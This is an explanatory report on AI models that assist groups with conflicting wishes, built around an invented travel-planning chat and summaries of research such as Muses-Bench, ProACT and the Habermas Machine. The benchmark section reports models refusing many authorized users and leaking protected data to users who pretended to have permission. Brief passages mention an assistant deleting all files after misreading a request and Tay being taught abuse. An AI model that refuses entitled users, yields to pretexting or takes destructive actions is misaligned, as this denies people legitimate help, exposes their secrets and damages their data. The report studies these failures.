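People can also manipulate algorithms that learn from demonstrations. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), examines a common method that averages features of everyone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that reproduces the average. Suppose the method gives each person a number for how much they care about a short journey. Ben's and Chloe's numbers are 2 each, and Ana wants the average to be 8. She has to behave like someone whose number is 20, since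 (20 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 8. The paper shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to work out.

Even honest participants can mislead an assistant that learns only what each of them likes best. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' examples, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would pick it when choosing alone, so an assistant that watched them choose would have no evidence in its favour.

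### When actions reveal what people want

Fickinger and colleagues found a way around Gibbard's theorem for situations in which people's own actions matter to them. They assume that person i chooses a demonstration τ_i to maximize

β · R_i(τ_i) + E[R_i(τ)],

where the first term is what the person gains directly from their own work and the second is what they expect to gain from the assistant's later action τ. The number β measures how much the direct gain counts. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, and β is greater than M, then everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others. For a single choice the reason is simple. Choosing something other than her favourite costs a person at least β, and steering the assistant can gain her at most M.

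Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement "collegial", because people get a large enough share of their rewards through their own work. This condition is hard to meet, since on a scale from 0 to 10, Ana's own actions would have to count more than ten times as much as the assistant's. In a simulated grid world, a strategic participant had an incentive to be honest only when β was above 100.

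A smaller β still reduces the temptation to vote strategically. Suppose everyone in the vote that includes Prague must first spend a weekend in the city they vote for, and the weekend counts as much as the meeting itself, so β is 1. An honest vote now gives Ana 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and a vote for Vienna gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly. For votes of this kind with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible preferences would let a person gain by voting strategically when β is 0, but only a ninth would when β is 1.

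In a chat, β is close to zero because Ana can type "Vienna, definitely" in a few seconds, without having to spend a weekend there first. Economists call such communication cheap talk.

What people say at work does have some consequences. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist remarks in less than a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That is plausible for racist abuse, which could get someone fired, but nobody would damage their reputation by scoring Vienna at 0 when they mean 5. Ana even has a social reason not to be honest, since an honest explanation would hurt her more than a vague remark about flights.

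The collegial condition therefore fails for most of what people write in a group chat, but it comes closer to holding for what they do outside it. If Ben spends an evening comparing studios in Lisbon, or Ana pays extra for a fare she can cancel, the effort or money makes the action stronger evidence of what they want than a message. An assistant will seldom see many such actions before the group decides.

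Later work on assistance games often doesn't address how to serve people who want different things. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, lets preferences differ between rounds but includes only one person and one assistant.

### The Habermas Machine

Rankings leave less room for exaggeration than scores, because a participant who opposes Lisbon can do no more than rank it last. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a working system that infers people's rankings and combines them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on small groups in the United Kingdom that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system works in five steps.

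1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects what the group will see.
5. Participants privately criticize the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects again.

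The third step is goal inference, because the participants haven't seen most of the drafts and so have stated no view on them. The fourth step aggregates the predicted preferences with a voting rule. Keeping these steps separate lets a designer change how much weight a minority gets without retraining the model that predicts people's preferences. The voting rule also prevents near-copies of one draft from splitting its support.

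Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediator in each group was a randomly chosen member who wrote statements for the others and could earn a bonus for each one they preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine outperforms a professional.

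In three further experiments with 1,692 people, group members moved towards the same position, and the margin between the two sides within a group widened by about eight percentage points on average. The margin didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

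These participants had an easier task than Ana, Ben and Chloe. They answered a direct question in private, so they didn't need to hint. They also had to agree only on a text, which can include a minority's reasons alongside the majority's, while the three colleagues have to choose one place to meet.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, explains the preference for rankings. A predecessor of the machine combined predicted strengths of preference, using rules that ranged from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The essay criticizes such rules because they assume that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and because they may reward people who overstate theirs. Rankings avoid that assumption, but Gibbard's theorem still applies to them. They also leave out how strongly people feel, so they record that Ana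 prefers Vienna but not that Lisbon is a 2 for her.

The essay also warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The voting rule would then treat everyone equally but rely on poor guesses about some people's views. Ana writes well enough, but she has chosen to be vague, so predictions about her may also be less accurate.

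One remedy in the essay is to account for uncertainty when combining people's preferences instead of settling on a single guess. Suppose Lisbon is worth 2 to Ana if she must be home by Friday and 8 if she needn't be. With the 0.52 probability calculated from her remark about flights, the expected lowest score for Lisbon is 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 8 = 4.9, just under Vienna's 5. With the 0.35 probability from a different prior, it is 5.9, and Lisbon wins even under the rule that helps the worst-off. Another remedy is to show people the predictions so that they can correct them, though in Ana's group the assistant would have to show each person only their own.

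Critics have questioned these systems' aim as well as their accuracy. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, which treats consensus as a precondition for discussion, not its goal. In response to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement because it reports their disagreement fairly.

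In more recent systems, AI agents can take part on behalf of their users. On Habermolt, a public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then write opinions and rank statements while the user is away. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared opinions that agents wrote from their notes with opinions that followed an interview on the topic. The opinions written from notes were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical in content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase.

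Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the comparison is tentative. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's output may reflect its own view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, even a fair voting rule would count the model's view many times. An assistant would run the same risk if it assumed that Ana and Chloe, who haven't stated their goals, want what people usually want from a team meeting.

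*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a group chat. The 879 participants chatted live by text in groups of three, for up to five minutes per discussion, about how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, each group had one round without a facilitator and two rounds facilitated by the same Gemini model. The model's instructions focused on summarizing the discussion in one of those rounds and on correcting problems such as premature agreement in the other.

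The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. Agreement already gave the groups more influence over the donations, so a facilitator may have had little room to increase it. The facilitators were also general models following a prompt, without the Habermas Machine's trained predictions or its vote. The Habermas Machine's success with private, structured rounds is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can reconcile people who are talking live.

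### Following rules about who decides

Some groups have already agreed how to weigh their members, and the assistant only has to follow the rule. Muses-Bench, a benchmark from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tests this ability. It describes the assistant's task as choosing the action a that achieves

max Σ_i w_i · U_i(a; C_i, p_i), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π).

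Here U_i measures how well the action serves user i, who has private information C_i, a level of authority p_i and a priority weight w_i. F is the set of actions that the stated policy Π permits, given the shared information C_share. For example, the policy can let a senior person's instruction override a junior's, or restrict a document to certain people.

The benchmark fixes the weights, the measures of benefit and the permitted actions in advance. As Yang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore tests whether a model follows stated rules, not whether it can infer unstated wishes or decide how to weigh them.

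They ran 26 models through three invented office scenarios.

- Several users give instructions, some of which conflict. A chief executive may order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to select the valid instructions and carry them out.
- The model guards confidential information, such as salaries. It has to answer authorized users and refuse the others, some of whom pretend to have permission or put it under pressure.
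- The model schedules a meeting for people who may reveal their availability only when asked.

The table gives scores out of 100 for five strong models and for the model with the lowest average. "Privacy" measures whether the model kept protected information from unauthorized users, and "service" measures how well it answered authorized ones.

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings arranged |
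|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62, while GLM-5.3's fell by only three points. One possible cause is that developers train models on conversations with a single "user" role. Yang, Zhu and colleagues had to put everyone's messages into that one role, with the sender's name in front of each.

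The assistants tended to protect privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it also failed many people who were entitled to an answer.

The effect of having other people in the conversation depended on the model. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues left the attacker as the only speaker, privacy declined less over the conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32% of cases. They suggest that legitimate users had helped GPT-5.2 follow the policy.

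Scheduling was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, arranged a valid meeting in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when participants didn't state their availability at the start. In a further test with four other models, a single organizer answered for everyone from their calendars. The constraints were the same, but success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The models could mostly solve the scheduling problem, and much of their difficulty came from keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves.

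The exact percentages depend on which model plays the simulated users. With a weaker one, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three models that the researchers retested. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases largely realistic, but even realistic simulated attendees give their availability when asked, whereas Ana would say that any city is fine.

The benchmark also makes authority simpler than it is among colleagues. In the conflict scenario, a number represents each user's rank. When the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior titles and told the models to ignore titles, three of four models complied, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. The researchers warn against treating the ranking as a recommendation, because an assistant that defers to seniority can reinforce existing inequalities of power. They would derive authority from explicit rules about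 ownership, delegation and consent.

By that standard, the manager has authority over the budget because the manager is responsible for the company's money. Ben has organized the last three meetings, which may entitle him to choose the hotel, but it gives him no authority over when Ana goes home. An assistant that inferred from the others' habit of going along with Ben that he generally outranks them would be imposing a rule that nobody had agreed to.

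### Acting on a wish without revealing it

Muses-Bench protects secrets with a list of the people who may see them. No such list covers Ana's Friday, and Ben and Chloe can infer it from what the assistant does, even if the assistant never mentions it.

A recommendation reveals more about what each person wants when people know the rule behind it. Suppose Ben knows that the assistant adds up scores, that he prefers Lisbon by four points, and that Chloe prefers it by three. If the assistant recommends Vienna and Ana is the only other person in the group, Ben can work out that the assistant estimates she prefers Vienna by more than seven points. In a group of thirty, he couldn't tell whose preferences had decided the result.

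A neutral proposal reveals less. The assistant could answer Ben's question about hotels by briefly comparing both cities, including return times. How much this reveals depends on how often the assistant makes such comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana has a Friday deadline, and that the assistant lists return times 90% of the time when it suspects one.

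| How often the assistant lists return times when it suspects nothing | Ben's probability of a deadline after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, Ben learns nothing about Ana, because he would have seen the return times anyway. For this to work, the assistant has to include return times in its comparisons routinely, not just choose careful wording when it suspects that someone needs them.

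This habit also answers the worry about fairness to Ben and Chloe. An assistant that mentioned only flight times, because they favour Vienna, would be promoting one principal's preference without telling the others. If it also lists the fares and hotels, some of which favour Lisbon, each participant gets the facts they would want. Ana may still not get her choice. Ben can reply that three hours don't matter much, and the comparison doesn't help her further unless she decides to say more.

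If the assistant messaged Ana privately, she could tell it more than she would tell the group. It could ask whether the return time matters, and whether it may tell the others that an early return is necessary without saying for whom. Ana would then decide what to disclose, although in a group of three the others might still guess. She would also learn that the assistant has been speculating about her reasons, which she may dislike. If its guess is wrong, the question would seem odd coming from the team's assistant.

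Privacy also makes exaggeration easier. Ben could falsely tell the assistant in private that he can't possibly go to Vienna, and neither Ana nor Chloe could object. The assistant couldn't tell his claim from Ana's true one. The assistant can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by using private claims to decide which facts and options to present, rather than to give anyone extra weight in a recommendation. It would then respond to Ana's message by listing cities with early flights home and to Ben's by listing alternatives to Vienna, and the group would still choose.

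Saying nothing protects Ana's secret best, as long as the assistant is usually quiet. But silence also favors Ben's proposal of Lisbon, because the group will probably go there if nobody adds anything. Lisbon has the highest total score, although it goes against the interest of the person who does worst.

For Ana, the routine comparison seems the best place to start. The assistant can offer it without being certain of her reasons, and it gives the others only a few more lines to read. If the assistant lists return times whenever a group compares cities, it can truthfully say so if Ben asks why it brought them up. If it listed them only because of Ana, its answer would either expose her or mislead him.

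## Choosing between acting, asking and staying silent

Ben's question about hotels gave the assistant a reason to post, so it could add the return times to its answer. More often, nobody has asked the assistant for anything. Suppose Ana has just written that the flights are long, and the assistant estimates a 0.52 probability that she must be home by Friday evening. It can propose a nearer city, ask whether the return time matters, or stay silent. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much a needless message would bother the people who read it.

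### When a guess is good enough to act on

Designers of office software faced this choice long before assistants were built on language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or filled one in for them to check.

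The rule behind this compares expected utilities, which are the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the person has goal G, and let A stand for acting on it. There are four outcomes, because the person either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. If u is the value of each outcome, then

EU(act) = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, not G)

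EU(don't act) = p · u(not A, G) + (1 − p) · u(not A, not G).

The program acts when the first value is larger. The two are equal at a threshold probability

p* = L / (L + B),

where L is what the person loses from an unwanted action and B is what she gains from a wanted one, each compared with doing nothing. If the loss and the gain are the same size, the program should act when p is above 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should act only above 0.9.

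The threshold changes with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. If the person is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers it.

An assistant that is unsure whether someone wants an action can also ask. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but someone who wants the action would rather have it without a question. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the person wants the action falls between two thresholds, with silence better below the lower one and acting better above the higher one. Horvitz describes how LookOut makes these choices but doesn't measure whether people were better off with it.

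### The choice for Ana

LookOut served one person. In the team's channel, everyone has to read a message that may help only Ana. Suppose, for illustration, that proposing a nearer city is worth 10 points if she must be home by Friday and −4 if she needn't be. Any message costs 0.5 points per participant, a question costs a further 1.5, and silence is worth nothing. If the assistant asks, it gets a true answer and proposes a nearer city only if the answer is yes. With three participants, the values are

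acting: 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.8

asking: 0.52 × 10 − 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.2

silence: 0.

Asking is best, by a small margin. The next table shows what happens in larger groups.

| Participants | Acting | Asking | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |

With eight participants, the assistant should stay silent even though Ana's need is as great as before, because its message would take up more people's attention and still help only her. In a real group of eight, others might also want to be home early, and a proposal that helped two people could again be worth making.

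With three participants, the assistant should stay silent if the probability is below 0.30, ask if it is between 0.30 and 0.625, and propose a nearer city if it is higher. With eight, it should stay silent up to 0.55. The choice also depends on the prior. If Ana has stayed late after the last two meetings, the earlier calculation put the probability at 0.35, so a question is barely worthwhile with three people. If she has twice turned down plans for a Friday evening, the probability was 0.81, and the assistant should propose the nearer city without asking first.

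Asking wins narrowly only because the calculation leaves out the second message the assistant has to post, proposing a city, if Ana says yes. Counting that message lowers the value of asking from 2.2 to 1.4, and acting becomes the best choice for three people.

Giving silence a value of zero also assumes that nobody else will help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ben or Chloe will suggest somewhere nearer without prompting. Silence is then worth 0.52 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.6 points, more than acting or asking. This possibility didn't arise with LookOut, because its user was reading her email alone.

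The calculation also considers only the probability that Ana wants to be home by Friday, but a nearer city would suit her too if she simply disliked long flights. When the earlier list of goals included that possibility, "home by Friday" had a probability of 0.32 and disliking long flights had 0.39, which gives a probability of 0.71 that a nearer city would suit her. At that probability, the assistant should propose one without asking if shorter flights are worth as much to someone who dislikes flying as to someone with a deadline, but they probably aren't.

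### What makes a question worth its cost

A question can help only if some answer would change what the assistant does. Asking Ben whether the meeting room should have internet access is pointless, because he will say yes. If the assistant would otherwise act at once, asking Ana is useful because she might say no, which would prevent an unwanted proposal. If the probability that she will say yes is 0.52, asking avoids an expected penalty of 0.48 × 4 = 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.5-point penalty for asking. At 0.9, it would avoid only 0.4 points, so the assistant should skip the question.

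This also assumes that Ana answers truthfully, but in front of Ben and Chloe she would say that any city is fine. Suppose that when she does have to be home, she admits it in the channel with probability t. Even without deducting points for the follow-up message, asking is then worth 5.2t − 3. That beats silence only if t is above 58%, and an immediate proposal only if t is above 92%. If she never admits it, asking loses 3 points and leaves her worse off than the formula shows, because having said in the channel that any city is fine makes it harder for her to object later.

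A private question avoids this and takes up only one person's attention. In the table, every message carries a penalty, including the proposal that follows a yes, and Ana is assumed to be truthful in each case.

| | Three participants | Eight participants |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a nearer city in the channel | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Ask in the channel, then propose if she says yes | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| Ask her privately, then propose if she says yes | 2.4 | 1.1 |

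Asking privately is best for both groups, and with eight participants it is the only option better than silence. But this assumes that private and public questions burden Ana equally, at 1.5 points each, and she may find a private one more intrusive. With three participants, asking privately is no longer better than an immediate proposal once the private question's burden rises above about 2.1 points.

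In a group, the assistant also has to decide whose answer to accept. Any of the three colleagues can state the budget, so the assistant can ask whoever seems least busy, but only Ana can say whether she has to be home on Friday. If the assistant asks everyone about return times and Ben replies "we're flexible", it has learned something about Ben's schedule but very little about Ana's. In the scheduling test described earlier, one organizer had everyone's calendar and so could answer reliably for the whole group.

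Asking Chloe what she wants from the meeting may be useful even if she doesn't know yet, because the question could prompt her to think about it. But the assistant shouldn't treat her first answer as a preference she had all along.

Models also have to detect when a question is needed and interpret the answer correctly. The two models in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning tests had trouble with both.

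Sometimes the assistant can offer more limited help that doesn't require a reply. Horvitz recommends that a program give less precise help when it is uncertain. When LookOut could determine that an email was about a meeting but not which day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, a line of return times is useful whether Ana has a deadline or just dislikes flying. Using the earlier figures, its expected benefit is 3.7 points if the assistant is already answering Ben. Posting it as a separate message would subtract 1.5 points, leaving 2.2.

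### ProACT: speaking when the group is stuck

These figures are all invented, and no assistant in a real chat knows that a wrong proposal loses 4 points. Recent systems mostly skip the arithmetic and have a language model judge whether to send a message. ProACT, from Yang and colleagues, makes this judgment at each turn by looking for signs that the group is in trouble.

1. A language model reads the conversation, with speakers' names, and decides which of eight kinds of breakdown is present, if any. It also decides whether the breakdown warrants a message.
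2. If it doesn't, ProACT outputs nothing.
3. If it does, ProACT selects the "skill" that matches the breakdown. A skill is a short written procedure that covers when to use it, what evidence to look for, how to stay neutral and what form the message should take.
4. The model follows the skill and writes a brief message to the group, without naming the breakdown or explaining its reasoning.

In formulas, the steps are (b_t, z_t) = Diagnose(H_t), then k_t = r(b_t), then a_t = π_k(H_t). Here b_t is the breakdown, z_t is 1 if the breakdown warrants a message and 0 otherwise, k_t is the skill, and a_t is the message or silence. The table lists the eight breakdowns with invented examples from the three colleagues' conversation.

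| Breakdown | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Compare the incompatible wishes neutrally | Ben wants the cheapest trip and Ana the shortest |
| Uncertainty | Ask a focused question | Nobody knows whether the manager is coming |
| Underspecified plan | Point out missing details | Everyone agrees on Lisbon, but nobody is booking it |
| Forgotten constraint | Remind the group of it | Ben suggests a fourth day, though they had agreed on three |
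| Goal drift | Return to the open decision | The choice of city turns into a discussion of restaurants |
| Discussion loop | Suggest a way to decide | Ben and Chloe compare the same fares for the third time |
| Participation imbalance | Invite missing views | Ben is ready to decide, and Chloe hasn't replied |
| Risky commitment | Point out what is unresolved | Ben is about to buy tickets before they have a meeting room |

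A breakdown alone doesn't justify a message. If Chloe has already asked who will book the flights, ProACT should stay silent, because the group is solving the problem itself. This matches the case where silence was worth 2.6 points because Ben or Chloe might help.

Ana's remark about flights doesn't clearly fit any of the eight. If Ben kept planning for Lisbon, ProACT might detect a participation imbalance and invite Ana and Chloe to comment, but Ana would reply that any city is fine.

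Yang and colleagues tested ProACT on 3,244 points in conversations, each with a reference label for whether an assistant should speak. The labels are split evenly between speaking and staying silent. They took 2,444 of the points from public GitHub discussions of software problems and a collection of meeting transcripts. The other 800 are synthetic, made by adapting long task scenarios into group chats and inserting a breakdown.

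With all five models tested, ProACT did better on every measure than the same model simply generating the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judged the results. The gain was largest for Kimi K2.5, whose share of appropriate actions rose from 22% to 87%.

With GPT-5.4, the ordinary version replied at every point labelled for silence, while ProACT replied at 39.3% of them. Much of ProACT's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with an assistant that never stayed silent. A more demanding test would compare ProACT with GPT-5.4 given a one-line instruction to speak only when needed.

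The judge's ratings also conflicted with the labels. At points labelled for silence, it rated 65.2% of the ordinary version's replies appropriate. ProACT scored 89.6% at those points, even though it spoke at more than a third of them. At points labelled for a message, the judge rated 83.5% of ProACT's silences appropriate. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the right moment to speak is often ambiguous. It may also mean that the judge rates most reasonable behaviour as appropriate, in which case a high score is weak evidence of good judgment.

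Several language models labelled the real examples, then two doctoral students reviewed only the 740 doubtful cases and kept 694 of them. The students would not have seen cases where all the models made the same clear mistake. The people in the original conversations, who could have said whether they wanted help, provided neither the labels nor the scores.

The test also splits evenly between speech and silence, unlike a normal channel. Suppose only 5 of 100 messages call for a reply and ProACT behaves as it did in the test, where it stayed silent at about 28% of the points labelled for a message. It would post roughly four of the five needed replies, along with about 37 that the labels count as unnecessary. Even if the judge is right that many of those 37 are acceptable, most teams would probably mute an assistant that replied to two messages in five.

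The benefit also grew as conversations got longer. On a five-point scale of message quality, ProACT improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.23 points within the first ten turns and by 1.40 points after turn 500. Three people choosing a city may decide within ten messages, so the benefit to them may be small.

### Other triggers and other measures of success

Unlike people in a work discussion, friends sharing photographs of their pets have no plan that can break down. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant for social chats a broader set of reasons to speak. After every message, a small language model reads the last twenty messages and selects one of six actions: stay silent, offer emotional support, make a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or soften the tone of a quarrel. A large model writes a reply only when the small one selects an action other than silence,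 which reduces the text the large model processes to about a third.

Another small model removes identifying details before the text goes to the large model on a remote server. This protects the group's privacy from the company that runs the server, but it wouldn't keep Ana's secret from Ben.

Shen and colleagues collected conversations from nearly 50 group chats, with the members' consent, to train the small model. GPT-4o labeled where an assistant should have spoken, and three people corrected its labels for the 500 test examples. The table shows how often a model's choice to speak or stay silent matched the final labels.

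| | Timing accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 86.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, trained on the data | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.3% |
| Random guessing | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |

The small model, Qwen-3-4B, scored far higher on timing than the large ones, but the labels were deliberately designed to favour speaking too often over missing opportunities. A model trained on these labels learns to speak often, while a model not trained on them loses points for staying silent. Shen and colleagues attribute the large models' low scores to their caution. GPT-4o did worse than chance even though it had drafted the original labels, perhaps because it could see later messages when labelling but not during the test.

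Participants in live chats gave more direct evidence. Groups of six rated the full system's timing 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the small model that decides when to speak. In a questionnaire after all the experiments, 64% said the assistant joined at the right moments and 9% felt some discomfort. Only 30 people took part. They had come to discuss assigned topics with a chatbot, and a team trying to book flights may be less patient with one.

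In negotiations, an assistant can count as successful if it brings the parties closer together. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) used six training cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation program, such as a disagreement between a drug company and a health insurer about a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, each with a ranked list of preferences. The more elaborate of two mediators looked for negative emotions, errors in reasoning, failures of communication and differences in how the parties saw the issue. It used these to score its "motivation to intervene" and spoke when the score passed a threshold.

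GPT-4.1 estimated each party's position from what that party said and scored how much each pair agreed. The measure of success was the rise in average agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten. The table shows this rise for parties with different ways of handling conflict.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate one another | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
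| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| No assigned style | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Compete | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

The elaborate mediator helped when the parties competed openly. When they avoided contentious topics, agreement rose less with it than with no mediator. That row is the most relevant to Ana, who is avoiding a contentious topic. Each figure averages only 30 simulated negotiations, so the differences may be partly chance. Real people who avoid a subject may also behave differently from a model instructed to avoid it.

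More agreement may not mean better help, either. Liu and colleagues' main measure of success is based on agreement, so an assistant that persuaded Ana to write "sure" would have succeeded by it. Yet they found almost no correlation (0.01) between the rated quality of an intervention and its immediate effect on agreement. They suggest that a good mediator sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open, which temporarily lowers agreement.

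Each system therefore rewards a different assistant.

| System | What triggers a message | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ProACT | A breakdown that the group isn't already repairing | A language model approves of the action |
| GroupGPT | A small model's choice among six actions | The choice matches the labels, and users give high ratings |
| ProMediate | A score for the need to intervene passes a threshold | Simulated parties agree more than they did at the start |

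None of the three subtracts a penalty for each person who has to read the message, so none would automatically make an assistant speak less in a group of eight than in a group of three. They also don't measure whether an assistant met a need that someone had deliberately left unstated.

### Who sets the threshold

Designers can also let users decide how readily an assistant speaks. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the four outcomes, or set one probability threshold for questions and another for actions. In manual mode, they could have a small check mark appear on LookOut's icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. Moving the cursor over the icon showed the action it would have taken. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like "an intuitive, courteous butler", so it withdrew after a while if a user didn't answer its question.

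These controls assume one user with one set of preferences. In a group channel, Ben may want the assistant to offer ideas freely while Chloe wants it to speak only when mentioned, and both will see whatever it posts. *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (2025), by Stephanie Houde and colleagues, addresses this kind of control in groups. Liu and colleagues count it among the qualitative studies of assistants that speak unasked, and note that there are still few systematic ways to evaluate such assistants.

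An assistant could reasonably treat public and private messages differently. Only Ana reads a private offer, so she could set her own threshold for receiving one. For messages in the channel, the group could agree on a threshold or use the strictest one any member has chosen. Yang and colleagues also recommend that people be able to recognize an assistant's interventions, challenge them and turn them off. The check mark could also work in a group, since anyone interested could open the suggestion and the others could ignore it.

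### What developers tell their models

Developers also influence how far a language model reads beyond a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, although OpenAI says its products don't yet fully match it. Under the October 2025 edition, models should respect both the wording and the intent of instructions. Hints from context, background knowledge or the user's history can override some default rules, called guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user hasn't mentioned swearing.

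The document also warns against misreading a request, as when a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. OpenAI therefore tells the model to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, to ask a clarifying question where appropriate, and to take extra care with effects that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This is close to Horvitz's reasoning, in which the greater the loss from a wrong action, the more probable the user's goal must be to justify acting on it.

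In Slack, Claude needs someone's permission before it starts longer work on a message that doesn't tag it, so Anthropic's limit depends partly on the size of the task. This rule is easier to apply than a judgment about intent, but it offers less protection in Ana's case because a single short sentence could expose her.

The October 2025 rules also fit a group awkwardly. They rank OpenAI's instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible when one person changes her mind, but Ana, Ben and Chloe are all users, so their instructions rank equally. If Ana asks for cities with an early flight home and Ben then writes "just Lisbon, please", applying the rule literally would drop Ana's request because Ben wrote last.

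A developer could prevent this with an instruction at the higher level, for instance that one participant's request never cancels another's. The rules are already stricter about quoted text. If Ben pastes in a line from their manager, the model should treat the line as information that has no authority unless a valid instruction gives it some.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. That could matter in a group, because "since we all want Lisbon" is an unsupported premise if only Ben has said so. The notes don't list a change to the rules on intent, but they mention some small changes without describing them.

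### Is it presumptuous to act on a guess?

Ana could reasonably object to all of this. She didn't ask the assistant for anything, and when she goes home is her own business. People often have a reason for leaving something unsaid, and an assistant that treats every omission as a problem to solve doesn't respect that. If it guesses wrong, she also has to correct it in front of her colleagues.

An assistant that never goes beyond the literal request also fails people. Ben asked which hotels in Lisbon have a meeting room. A literal answer could list four hotels that cost more than the whole budget and leave out the rented studio that would suit him better. The bank's chatbot failed its customer in the same way when it paid the rent at once. People leave out details because they expect a competent listener to fill them in, and for many tasks, spelling out every condition would take longer than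 doing the task.

This reply is convincing for Ben, because he made a request and the assistant is working out how to fulfil it. It is weaker for Ana, who made none. When the assistant proposes a nearer city on her behalf, it is deciding that she has a problem and that it should help, rather than interpreting an instruction.

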